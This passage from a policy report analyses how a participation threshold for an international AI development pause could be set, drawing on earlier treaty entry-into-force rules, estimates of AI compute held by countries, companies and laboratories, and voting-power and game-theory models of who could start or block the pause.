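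Finland's fleet is well under one per cent of the world total, but it was enough to determine the date because the margin was so small. For the ten months before that, shipowners had to plan for expensive equipment without knowing when the rules would begin. Anyone could have checked the result in a minute if the treaty had used a fixed table, as Paris did. When the denominator changes over time, a share near the threshold can cross it, or slip back, without any state doing anything.

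Panama could have ended the wait much earlier by joining. It joined in October 2016, a month after the convention had met its threshold, and raised the members' share from about 35 per cent to about 53.

Panama has this weight because a ship's tonnage counts toward the state where it is registered, its flag state. Panama and Liberia run open registries, which accept ships from owners in any country and compete on fees, taxes and crewing rules. A ship may belong to a Greek company, carry Chinese goods with a Filipino crew, and count as Liberian. Owners in Greece, China and Japan control about two-fifths of the world fleet, while the registries of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands hold more than two-fifths.

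Compute raises the same difficulty, because a company based in one country can own chips in a data centre in another. Suppose companies in state A own 70 per cent of all compute and companies in states B, C, D and E own the other 30 per cent, but chips that provide 20 of A's 70 percentage points are in data centres in D. If chips count for the country that houses them instead of the owner's country, A's share falls to 50 per cent, D's rises to 25, and B, C, D and E together have 50. Those four could then meet a threshold of half of all compute without A.

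Ships are counted by flag because the flag state has the legal power to inspect and certify them. The equivalent for chips is the power to make them stop, and two countries could claim it. The host country can cut off the electricity, and the owner's country can give orders to the company. An agreement would have to choose one of them to avoid counting some chips twice.

The Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling, which the IMO's members adopted in May 2009, added a third test. It required 15 states and 40 per cent of world tonnage. Those states' shipbreaking yards also had to have a recycling volume, measured by their busiest year in the previous ten, of at least 3 per cent of the states' combined fleet.

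The third test was included because the states that register ships are mostly not the ones that break them up. Without it, the convention could have taken effect with few yards in which to apply its recycling rules. But a new member could make the test harder to pass. If the members' fleets total 600 million tons, their yards need to handle 18 million. If a state with 200 million tons of registered ships and no yards then joins, the requirement rises to 24 million, and members with yards for 20 million would no longer pass.

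Liberia and Bangladesh joined on the same day in June 2023. Liberia's very large fleet added tonnage but also raised the recycling capacity required, and Bangladesh brought some of the world's largest shipbreaking yards. The convention then met all three tests and came into force in June 2025, 16 years after its adoption. An extra test can bring in a kind of party that the other two would miss, such as the countries that make chips, but it also gives those parties another way to delay everyone else.

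### Ninety per cent of trade

The Information Technology Agreement comes closest to a pure share rule. In December 1996, at a World Trade Organization (WTO) meeting in Singapore, 29 governments agreed to remove tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and similar goods. They would start removing them only if participants representing approximately 90 per cent of world trade in those products had accepted by 1 April 1997, with no minimum number of governments.

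The first 29 governments had about 83 per cent. More joined over the winter, the total passed 90 per cent in time, and the first tariff cuts followed in July.

The threshold was set so high to limit free riding. WTO rules required participants to give the lower tariffs to every WTO member, including those that kept their own tariffs. An exporter in a country outside the agreement could therefore sell more to the participants while its government gave up nothing. The 90 per cent rule did not stop this, but it limited the share of trade that could benefit.

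A pause has the same free-rider problem, but it is harder to solve. Governments that cut these tariffs also made computers cheaper for their own firms, so many had reason to join regardless of what others did. Outsiders that kept their tariffs could not undo the benefits for everyone else.

A 90 per cent threshold also makes some parties essential without listing them, because any party with more than 10 per cent has a veto. In 1997 the United States, the European Union and Japan each had one. In the five-party example, both A and B would have to join. Unlike the test ban's annex, the threshold lets smaller parties refuse without stopping the agreement, as long as their combined share is no more than 10 per cent. China was outside at the start, joined in 2003 and soon became the largest exporter of these goods.

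### The eight agreements compared

The times below run from adoption to entry into force, and the last column covers the parties with the most weapons, emissions, consumption, ships or trade. Negotiators choose a threshold knowing roughly which states are willing to join, so a short time may be due more to those states' willingness than to the threshold.

| Agreement | Rule | Time to entry into force | Were the parties that mattered most in? |
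|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons ban | Headcount: 50 states | 3.5 years | No: no nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Nuclear test ban | Named parties: 44 states | Not in force after 30 years | No: the United States, China and Russia are among the nine missing |
| Kyoto Protocol | Double: 55 parties and 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions | 7.2 years | Partly: Russia, Japan and the EU were in, but not the United States, and China had no target |
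| Paris Agreement | Double: 55 parties and 55% of world emissions | 0.9 years | Yes at the start, but the United States has since left twice |
| Montreal Protocol | Double: 11 ratifications and two-thirds of 1986 consumption | 1.3 years | Yes, though China and India joined later |
| Ballast Water Management Convention | Double: 30 states and 35% of tonnage | 13.6 years | Mostly: Liberia and Panama were in, but not the United States |
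| Hong Kong Convention | Triple: 15 states, 40% of tonnage and a minimum recycling volume | 16.1 years | Yes: Liberia, Panama, India and Bangladesh |
| Information Technology Agreement | Share: about 90% of trade in the products | 0.3 years | Yes, though China joined later |

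## How is AI compute divided, and what would a given share require?

Governments have no official table of AI compute, whereas the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol had one listing each industrialised country's emissions. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that derives them from customs records, company accounts and analysts' reports.

### Shares by country

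Since 2022, about 72 per cent of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The remaining 18 per cent or so is spread across all other countries combined. The estimate dates from October 2026 and relies on customs records, which are informative because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory joins a processor to its memory.

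The American share is rising. The United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

Other estimates differ, mostly over China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about 75 per cent and China at 15 per cent of the performance of the large clusters in its dataset. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also used Epoch's data on clusters, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage over China at nine to one, compared with about seven to one in the customs data and five to one in the cluster data. China's share is therefore probably between 8 and 15 per cent, though smuggled chips make this uncertain.

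The choice of unit makes a difference of similar size. 何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models, so its share of compute is much lower. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of chips at about 11 per cent, measured by the electricity they draw.

H100-equivalents are also a simplification, because Epoch compares chips only by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. This leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured by 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. An agreement would need to define the unit in its text, because parties with different chips would gain from different definitions.

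### Shares by company

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google held the most, with around 25 per cent of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Both figures are central estimates.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American laboratories were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The last column below shows each estimate as a share of the five laboratories' total of about 6.1 million.

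| Laboratory | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute. The ranges are widest for DeepMind and Meta because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips among their AI labs, other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

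If a threshold counted compute by owner, OpenAI's signature would add almost nothing, even though OpenAI probably used the most compute of the five. Amazon's signature would add a lot, although Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes Amazon's in-house AI lab as much less advanced than Google's or Meta's.

These figures are also a year old. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and SpaceX has started renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

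### Owner, host and user

Suppose an American cloud company owns 100,000 H100-equivalents in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips count towards the United States' share if an agreement assigns compute by owner, Malaysia's if it assigns compute by host, and China's if it assigns compute by user.

Chinese developers have rented chips abroad on a large scale. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remotely using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent chips they cannot buy. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with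 chip controls* (2026), so these rentals may become less common.

The five-party example shows how much the choice can matter. As before, companies from A own 70 per cent of all compute but keep 20 percentage points of it in data centres in D. Suppose developers from C rent half the chips in those data centres, or 10 points.

| Party | By owner | By host | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 60% |
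| B | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| C | 6% | 6% | 16% |
| D | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| E | 4% | 4% | 4% |

If A and D join an agreement that requires 75 per cent of compute, they meet the threshold exactly when compute is counted by owner or by host, and the pause starts. When it is counted by user, they have only 65 per cent, because C's developers, who have not agreed to pause, use A's chips for 10 per cent of the total.

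A's cloud companies may have agreed to stop training frontier models themselves, but a rental contract normally lets the customer decide what to run. The same thing could happen within one country. Amazon and Google have supplied most of Anthropic's compute. If both of them paused their own training and Anthropic didn't, the participating share, counted by owner, would include the chips Anthropic was still training on.

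An agreement could require cloud companies to refuse frontier training runs by outsiders. The cloud companies would then need to know what their customers were running, and they might have to break multiyear contracts. A customer they turned away could try a cloud company that had not joined.

Governments have stronger tools. The United States, for example, can include conditions on cloud use in its export licences for American chips, even when a foreign company owns the data centre. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the United States had not historically done so.

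A cautious drafter could count a chip only if its owner, host and user had all joined. A and D would then have 65 per cent. A and C would have 56 per cent, because the chips in D would not count. This is the safest method, but it needs three sets of records, while the others need one.

### What to divide by

The denominator could be all the chips in the world, or only the newest ones, or only those doing a particular kind of work.

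| Denominator | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | All AI chips in use, including those that serve customers or choose advertisements | Chips on order |
| New chips per year | Chips delivered in the past year | Everything older |
| Training compute | Training runs and, depending on the definition, research experiments | Chips that run finished models, which could switch to training |
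| Compute used by frontier developers | Research, training and customer service at listed developers | Unlisted developers, and cloud capacity that a listed developer could rent later |

**Installed chips.** Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents; the earlier examples used ten million for illustration. The five American laboratories' 6.1 million is about 36 per cent of the world total, or somewhat less if that total dates from before December 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reaches a similar conclusion.

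If the rule counted compute by who uses it, all five laboratories could therefore sign a pause and still fall short of a threshold of half the world's installed compute. The rest of the compute includes chips used to select advertisements, run web search features and serve other cloud customers. Much of this work has little to do with frontier development, but the same chips could be switched to it.

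**New chips per year.** Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60 per cent of installed compute is less than a year old. Shares of new chips are therefore fairly close to shares of installed chips, and a year-old table of installed chips would miss more than half of current compute. But a developer that stopped buying chips would soon have a share of zero by this measure, even if it was still training models on a million old chips.

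**Training compute** is the closest of the four to what a pause would restrict. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve customers. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of its total compute, so the figure for training compute depends heavily on whether experiments count as training. Only the developer knows the exact split, and it can change the split by moving chips between tasks.

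Measuring participation by **compute used by frontier developers** excludes advertising and most other ordinary uses, but someone has to decide which developers to include. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers in principle, but its estimates so far cover only the five American ones. If negotiators used those estimates as they stand, a pause could cover 100 per cent of the counted compute without any Chinese members.

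### Who supplies the chips

A share of chip supply measures who can add to the world's compute, and the leading countries are different at each stage of production.

| Stage | Main producers | Current share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns | ASML (Netherlands) | All commercial machines |
| Making leading AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost all |
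| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all between them; SK Hynix sold more than half in 2025 |
| Designing AI chips, or accelerators | Nvidia, Google and Amazon (United States) | Nvidia over 60% of installed compute; Google and Amazon much of the rest |

The figures for chip design and TSMC's position come from Stanford HAI. The Netherlands alone could meet a threshold set as a share of lithography machines, and Taiwan alone could meet one set as a share of finished chips. Neither country has a leading AI developer. A pause that began with either could slow the growth of compute elsewhere, but it would leave existing chips where they are.

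A supplier's nationality can be as unclear as a cloud chip's. TSMC is Taiwanese but now makes some of Nvidia's chips in Arizona. ASML's machines are Dutch but need German mirrors and American light sources. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record where companies have their headquarters and where production takes place. They link Swiss companies to nine positions but find only one on Swiss territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory. They caution that neither a company's headquarters nor its production sites are enough to show that a government has control.

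China can make its own accelerators, but not many. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Feith, in an article for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 or 2 per cent as much as the United States in 2026. "The United States" here must mean American designers, since TSMC makes most of their chips in Taiwan.

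Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its chips, shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about as much computing power as China had in total at the end of 2025, based on Epoch's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would make up roughly a third of China's stock.

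China's share of the world's compute is higher than its share of production because it imports chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States let three million of Nvidia's H200 chips be exported to China in 2026. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same computing speed, so these sales would add the equivalent of three million H100s, which is more compute than China had at the end of 2025. American export policy could therefore change China's weight in a share rule much faster than Huawei's chip production could.

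### The smallest groups that would be enough

The table below lists the fewest states or companies that could meet each of four possible thresholds. "Points" are percentage points of the total in that row.

| What counts | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, by host: compute added since 2022 | United States (72%) | United States and China (82%) | United States, China and others with 8 points | United States, China and others with 13 points |
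| States, by host: new compute, first half of 2026 | United States (78%) | United States | United States and others with 12 points | United States and others with 17 points |
| Companies, by owner: installed compute, end of 2025 | Google and two or three of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | Those five (71%) and others with 4 points | Those five and others with 19 points | Those five and others with 24 points |
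| Laboratories, by user: the five American laboratories' total, December 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind (54%) | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta | All five | All five |
| Laboratories, by user: all installed compute, December 2025 | Out of reach for the five (about 36%) | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| States, by designer: new AI chips, 2026 | United States | United States | United States | United States, probably |

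The United States can reach 50 per cent alone in every row that counts states. Whether it can reach 75 per cent alone depends on which compute is counted. It falls 3 percentage points short on compute added since 2022, so a second state would have to join. That would most naturally be China, though any other state with a 3 per cent share would be enough. On new compute from the first half of 2026, the United States passes 75 per cent by 3 points.

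If an agreement had to cover 90 per cent of the compute added since 2022, it would be difficult to leave China out. Without China, the United States would need every other country to join, and the total would only just reach 90 per cent. The United States and China together would still be 8 points short. Europe 2031 assumes that Europe will have about 5 per cent of the world's compute in 2031. If Europe already had that much, adding all of it would bring the total to 87 per cent, so the agreement would also need hosts in Asia, the Gulf or elsewhere. A 95 per cent threshold could not be met without China.

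A rule that counted chips by the designer's country could probably reach 95 per cent with the United States alone, because Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's and Nvidia is only one of several American designers. China would have no say in whether the pause started, even though it has about a tenth of the world's compute.

Public figures on chip ownership become vague above 71 per cent. SpaceX is the most likely sixth member. If it owned all the compute its laboratory used in December 2025, it would add about 3.6 points and bring the total to 74.6, just short of 75. Reaching 90 per cent would require nearly every remaining owner outside China, or several Chinese companies. Epoch groups many of the smaller owners as "Other", so it is unclear how many signatures this would take.

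The results for laboratories are even closer to the thresholds. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have 73.7 per cent of the five laboratories' total, so a 75 per cent threshold also requires Meta. But if DeepMind's compute were at the top of its range and the other four were at their central estimates, those three would have 77 per cent and could meet the threshold without Meta. With Meta, the central estimates give 89.96 per cent, which is about 2,300 H100-equivalents short of 90 per cent, and the uncertainty about DeepMind's compute alone is more than 600 times that shortfall.

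## Who can trigger or block the pause under each rule?

A party can block a pause by itself if everyone else's shares add up to less than the threshold. A holds 70 per cent of compute, so it has a veto under any share rule above 30 per cent. The United States would likewise have a veto under any threshold above about 28 per cent of the compute added since 2022. Under a rule that requires any three of the five parties, no party has a veto.

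| Rule | Smallest groups that can start the pause | Smallest groups that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Any three parties | Any three parties |
| 50% | A | A |
| 75% | A with B, C or D | A; or B, C and D together |
| 90% | A and B, with C or D | A; B; or C and D together |

E does not appear in the rows for share rules. A and E together hold 74 per cent, one point short of the 75 per cent threshold, and A, B and E hold 89 per cent, one point short of the 90 per cent threshold.

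### Power by joining order

The Shapley–Shubik index turns a table like this into one number for each party. Shapley and Shubik (1954) devised it for legislatures and committees in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. The calculation covers every order in which the parties could join one at a time. In each order, exactly one party takes the group over the threshold, and a party's index is the fraction of orders in which it does so. Five parties can join in 120 orders, and their indices add up to 1.

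Under the 75 per cent rule, E never makes a difference, so we need only consider the 24 orders in which A, B, C and D can join. A is pivotal in all of them except the six in which it joins first. In those six, the second to join is pivotal, and B, C and D are each second twice. A's index is therefore 18/24, or 3/4, and the other three each have an index of 2/24, or 1/12.

Under the 90 per cent rule, C is pivotal only when A and B have already joined and D has not, which happens in two of the 24 possible joining orders. D is likewise pivotal in two orders, and A and B are pivotal in ten each.

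| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 90% | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 100% | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Power does not follow compute closely. B has three times as much compute as D but the same power under the 75 per cent rule, and it has the same power as A under the 90 per cent rule. Napel (2017) gives a simpler case in *Voting Power*, in which three voters hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and a simple majority wins. Any two of them can pass a proposal, so all three have equal power.

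Luxembourg was in E's position in the early years of the European Economic Community. A proposal needed 12 votes. Luxembourg had one vote and every other member had an even number, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, as the post *Voting power* on the site Numbers and Shapes explains.

Small measurement errors can also change the index. If a revised count shifted 0.1 percentage points from D to C, A and D would hold 74.9 per cent and could no longer start a pause on their own under the 75 per cent rule. D's index would fall from 1/12 to 1/30, and E's would rise from zero to 1/30, because A, D and E could still start one together. Compute estimates are so uncertain that an index for a small party near the threshold means very little.

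The index also doesn't measure how hard the threshold is to reach. Every party scores 1/5 under both "three of five" and "all five", even though blocking the pause takes three refusals under the first rule and only one under the second. The index treats all joining orders as equally likely, but the parties with the least to give up tend to join first. If the five joined from smallest to largest, A would come last and be pivotal under every share rule in the table. Napel points out that the pivotal party is usually the least enthusiastic of those whose support is necessary, and so the one the others most need to win over with concessions.

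### Why a pivotal party might join

No court can force a major power to keep to a pause, so each member has to find it worthwhile to stay in. Barrett (1994) modeled agreements under this constraint in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In both of his models, the agreements did little better than no cooperation when many countries shared the resource.

As with Tabarrok's dike, a participation threshold can stop a pivotal party from free riding. *Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz, 2006) uses a simple model in which each country that pollutes lowers every country's payoff by 1, including its own. Suppose there are five countries and each gains 3 from its own pollution. If the agreement needs all five to ratify, a country gets 0 by ratifying with the others. If it refuses, all five pollute and it gets 3 − 5 = −2.

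If the threshold were four ratifications and the other four countries had ratified, the fifth could refuse and get 3 − 1 = 2. It would be a surplus party, because the others would meet the threshold without it.

In *Creating a good atmosphere*, Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) looked for the best minimum number of ratifications for a climate treaty. They found that this minimum was fairly robust to changes in circumstances, and that having many countries could even improve a treaty's prospects. Barrett's result is more pessimistic, but he studied what self-enforcing agreements can achieve, while they studied the effect of adding a minimum.

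*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models countries that choose the participation threshold before deciding whether to sign. The threshold holds together a coalition of some, but not all, of the countries. Even countries that do not plan to sign often agree to the threshold because it helps bind the others. A government's support for a threshold during negotiations is therefore weak evidence that it intends to join.

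A serious objection to this is that agreements usually end up with more members than the minimum, as the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, pointed out. Most of those members are surplus, so the threat of collapse cannot be what keeps them in. The panel suggested that the minimum may instead help countries coordinate by assuring each that it will not be acting alone.

Most treaties with low thresholds seem not to depend on any single member. The nuclear weapons ban, for example, now has far more members than it needed to take effect. An AI pause would have fewer important parties, and a rule requiring a high share of compute could let any one of several parties block the pause by staying out.

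### What each party gains

Suppose a party loses 1 for each percentage point of compute it pauses, and every party, whether or not it has joined the pause, gains 0.8 for each point anyone pauses. Suppose also that the pause lapses if participation falls below the threshold.

If A paused alone, it would lose 70 and gain 56, leaving it 14 worse off. If everyone paused, each party would gain 80, so even A would come out 10 ahead. But any surplus party does better by leaving, because for each of its points it avoids a loss of 1 and gives up a gain of only 0.8.

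| Who pauses | Points | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D and E | 15 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| A and B | 85 | −2 | 53 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| A, B and C | 91 | 2.8 | 57.8 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| All five | 100 | 10 | 65 | 74 | 75 | 76 |

**At 50 per cent**, A has all the power, but there is no pause. Once A has joined, nobody else is pivotal, so nobody else stays. A would lose 14 by pausing alone, so it refuses to join.

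**At 75 per cent**, the pause doesn't last. Say A, B and C have joined, with 91 points between them. C isn't needed, since A and B have 85 without it, and it gains 1.2 by leaving. A then gains 68 from the pause but loses 70 by taking part, so it leaves too and the pause lapses. Starting with a different group doesn't prevent this. A needs at least 87.5 points in the pause to gain as much as it loses. It can reach that only with B and at least one other party, which is never needed to reach 75 per cent.

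At a 90 per cent threshold, A, B and C are all pivotal. A gains 72.8 from the pause and loses 70, and B and C gain far more than they lose, so the pause holds without D and E. A pause by A, B and D would also work, with a net gain of 2 for A.

C and D would each like the other to be the third member. C gets 66.8 if it joins and 72 if D joins instead. If each waits for the other, participation stops at 85 per cent and everyone gets nothing.

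E has no power under the 75 or 90 per cent rule, yet under the 90 per cent rule it does as well as anyone, with 72.8. The index measures influence over whether a pause starts, so it is a poor guide to who benefits.

Under the **three-of-five** rule, C, D and E can trigger a pause on their own. Each of the three is pivotal and gains more than it gives up. A and B each gain 12 without giving up anything. Neither wants to join, because A would give up 70 to gain another 56, and B would give up 15 to gain another 12.

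Other results are possible, since seven of the ten groups of three would hold together on these payoffs, including A, B and C. If D and E refused first, and the others believed them, A would have to choose between a gain of 2.8 and no pause. But A does better if it refuses first and leaves the smaller parties to pause. Its refusal is also easy to believe, because it has so little to lose if the pause fails. In *Not It*, McEvoy studied this kind of race to opt out and found that players rushed more when free riding brought larger gains.

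### A laboratory test

These calculations assume that a pivotal party will join whenever it gains anything from joining. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) tested whether people behave that way.

Seventy-two participants played in fixed groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round, the six first voted on how many members an agreement would need, from one to six, and the most popular number won. They could see each other's votes and change their own for 60 seconds. They then decided whether to join, and could see how many of the others had joined, refused or not yet chosen. If enough people joined, each member gave up 10 for a common project. Otherwise, nobody paid.

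In half of the groups, every contribution up to the sixth benefited everyone, so the group would do best if everyone contributed. In the other half, contributions after the third added nothing, so the group would do best if three people contributed and three free rode. Each useful contribution was worth 4.5 to every player in some groups, and 5 to three players and 4 to the rest in others. This difference in payoffs had little effect on the results.

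| | Six members best | Three members best |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds played, all groups | 120 | 120 |
| Rounds in which the best number won the vote | 86 | 59 |
| Rounds in which that agreement then formed | 82 | 28 |
| Rounds in which any agreement formed | 102 | 57 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

The agreement formed 95 per cent of the time when it needed everyone and everyone's contribution was useful, but less than half the time when it needed three members and left three free riders, even though the members would have made money. With a return of 4.5 per contribution, a member of a three-person agreement earned 13.5, which was more than the 10 everyone earned if it failed but less than the 23.5 a free rider earned. In 29 of the 31 failures, a player who had voted to require at least three members blocked the agreement by refusing to join when it could not form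 without them. Eighteen of those players had voted for exactly three.

McEvoy and colleagues explain this as a dislike of being worse off than others. In their model, a player subtracts from their own earnings some multiple of the average amount by which the other players are ahead. In a three-person agreement, each member sees three of the five other players ahead by 10, which averages to 6 across all five. Refusing lowers that member's earnings by 3.5, so anyone with a multiple above about 0.58 would refuse.

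It would take much less to make A refuse. In a pause with B and C, A gains 2.8 but ends up about 65 behind the other four on average, so a multiple of 0.05 would be enough. Full participation fixed this problem in the laboratory but does not fix it here, because A still gives up 70 and E only 4.

The experiment had only a dozen groups playing for small stakes, so it can't establish how governments or companies would behave. The players were also equal in size, which makes it a better test of a headcount rule than of a share rule. But rivals in an AI race would probably care about relative position at least as much as the participants did, so a threshold that leaves A only slightly better off in theory may not persuade it to join.

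### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75 per cent rule fails by a small margin. If each point paused were worth 0.83 instead of 0.8, A would gain slightly from pausing with B alone, and the rule would work. At 0.75, even the 90 per cent rule would fail, because A would gain only 68.25 from a pause with B and C. The threshold would have to rise to about 95 per cent. Below 0.7, A would not join under any threshold.

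Nobody could measure the value of a pause that precisely, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern that the less a pause is worth to the largest compute holder, the more of the other holders it needs to join it. The calculation also treats every percentage point of compute as equally valuable, which would be wrong if a small amount of compute outside the pause could do most of the harm.

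The payoffs leave out what a paused party loses to competition when outsiders overtake it. Suppose it also loses 0.1 for each point of compute share that stays outside the pause. C would then gain 12 from a pause with D and E, but lose 6 for its own share and another 8.5 to competition from A and B. It would refuse, and so would D and E. A would still gain 1.9 from a pause with B and C. Even mild competition could therefore prevent the small pause that a headcount rule allows. A cautious developer the size of C might not want to sign a "three of five" pledge.

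A party may know its own costs but not those of its rivals. Kohnz finds that the best threshold then depends on the preferences of the most reluctant countries. If even they would prefer a world where nobody pollutes to one where everybody does, requiring every country to ratify is best. But if some countries gain so much from polluting that they would never ratify, the best threshold is the lowest one that still attracts the willing countries.

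The order of signing also matters when each country alone knows its own costs. Kohnz finds that if some countries will never ratify, the expected total gain is lower when countries ratify one by one than when they ratify simultaneously. Early decisions can reveal which countries are unwilling and discourage others that would have joined. This is a reason to collect signatures for a pause in private and announce them together, as the United States and China did with the Paris Agreement.

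A side payment from B to A would make the 75 per cent rule work. A loses only 2 from a pause with B, while B gains 53, so B could pay A 3 and still be 50 ahead. The payment might be access to a market or to chips, much as Russia secured terms for joining the World Trade Organization before it ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Even the 50 per cent rule could work if B, C, D and E together paid A a little more than 14. Each of them would gain 56 from A's pause, but each would prefer the other three to pay.

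A party that can block the pause may hold out for a payment it does not need. Under the 90 per cent rule, A would lose 2.8 if negotiations failed and B would lose 57.8, so A can more easily ask B for more. B can also threaten to walk away, but its threat is less convincing. C has much less bargaining power, because A and B can bring in D instead if C asks for too much.

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) modelled a similar problem, in which players divide a sum of money and each receives a fallback payment if negotiations break down. When everyone has to agree, players with better fallbacks get more. When not everyone has to agree, a good fallback can reduce a player's expected payoff, presumably because the others can leave out a player who would demand more. Experiments with three players supported several of the predictions but not all.

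If there is no pause, A can keep racing with the most compute in the world. It can use this fallback as leverage under any share rule with a threshold above 30 per cent. B gains the same kind of leverage only when the threshold is above 85 per cent, C above 94 per cent and D above 95 per cent.

Unless the pause lapses when participation falls below the threshold, A could help to start it under the 90 per cent rule and then withdraw, saving 70 and losing 56. A lapse clause, however, lets every pivotal member keep its veto for as long as the pause lasts.

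### How high to set the share

Raising the threshold guarantees A a larger pause in return for its own 70 points, but it also gives more parties a veto. The last column below shows the probability that enough willing parties would remain to meet the threshold if each party independently had a one-in-ten chance of refusing on any terms.

| Threshold | Parties with a veto | A's net gain if the threshold is only just met | Chance of enough willing parties |
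|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | −14 | 90% |
| 75% | A | −10 to −2 | 90% |
| 90% | A, B | 2 to 2.8 | 80% |
| 95% | A, B, C | 6 to 6.8 | 72% |
| 100% | All five | 10 | 59% |

The ranges in the third column depend on which smaller parties join. By comparison, enough parties would be willing under "three of five" 99 per cent of the time, though A might not be one of them.

A and the rest of the group would disagree about which rule is best. Across all five parties, each point paused produces a net gain of 3, so a pause of about 90 points is worth roughly 270 and a complete pause is worth 300. After allowing for the chance of refusal, the 90 per cent rule is worth about 217 to the group and the 100 per cent rule about 177. For A alone, the 100 per cent rule is worth about 5.9 and the 90 per cent rule only about 2. A would therefore push for unanimity, even though requiring it makes failure about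 twice as likely. If the chance of refusal were one in a hundred instead of one in ten, unanimity would be best for the group too.

*Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* finds that when groups cooperate voluntarily, a voting rule may have to give extra weight, and sometimes a veto, to those with the least reason to take part. This is a good argument for giving A more than its share of influence, since A has the most to give up and the least to gain. The 90 per cent rule gives B a veto, although B hardly needs one to persuade it to take part, because it would gain 57.8 from a pause with A and C.

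The parties would also bargain over the threshold. Kesternich (2015), in *Minimum participation rules in international environmental agreements*, asked delegates to international climate negotiations which rule they wanted. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour a large minimum number of members. Those from industrialised countries preferred a small club of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted a low emissions threshold, which would let the agreement start without their signature. AI negotiators may well divide in a similar way, with middle-sized holders of compute arguing for a compute threshold that the others can reach without them.

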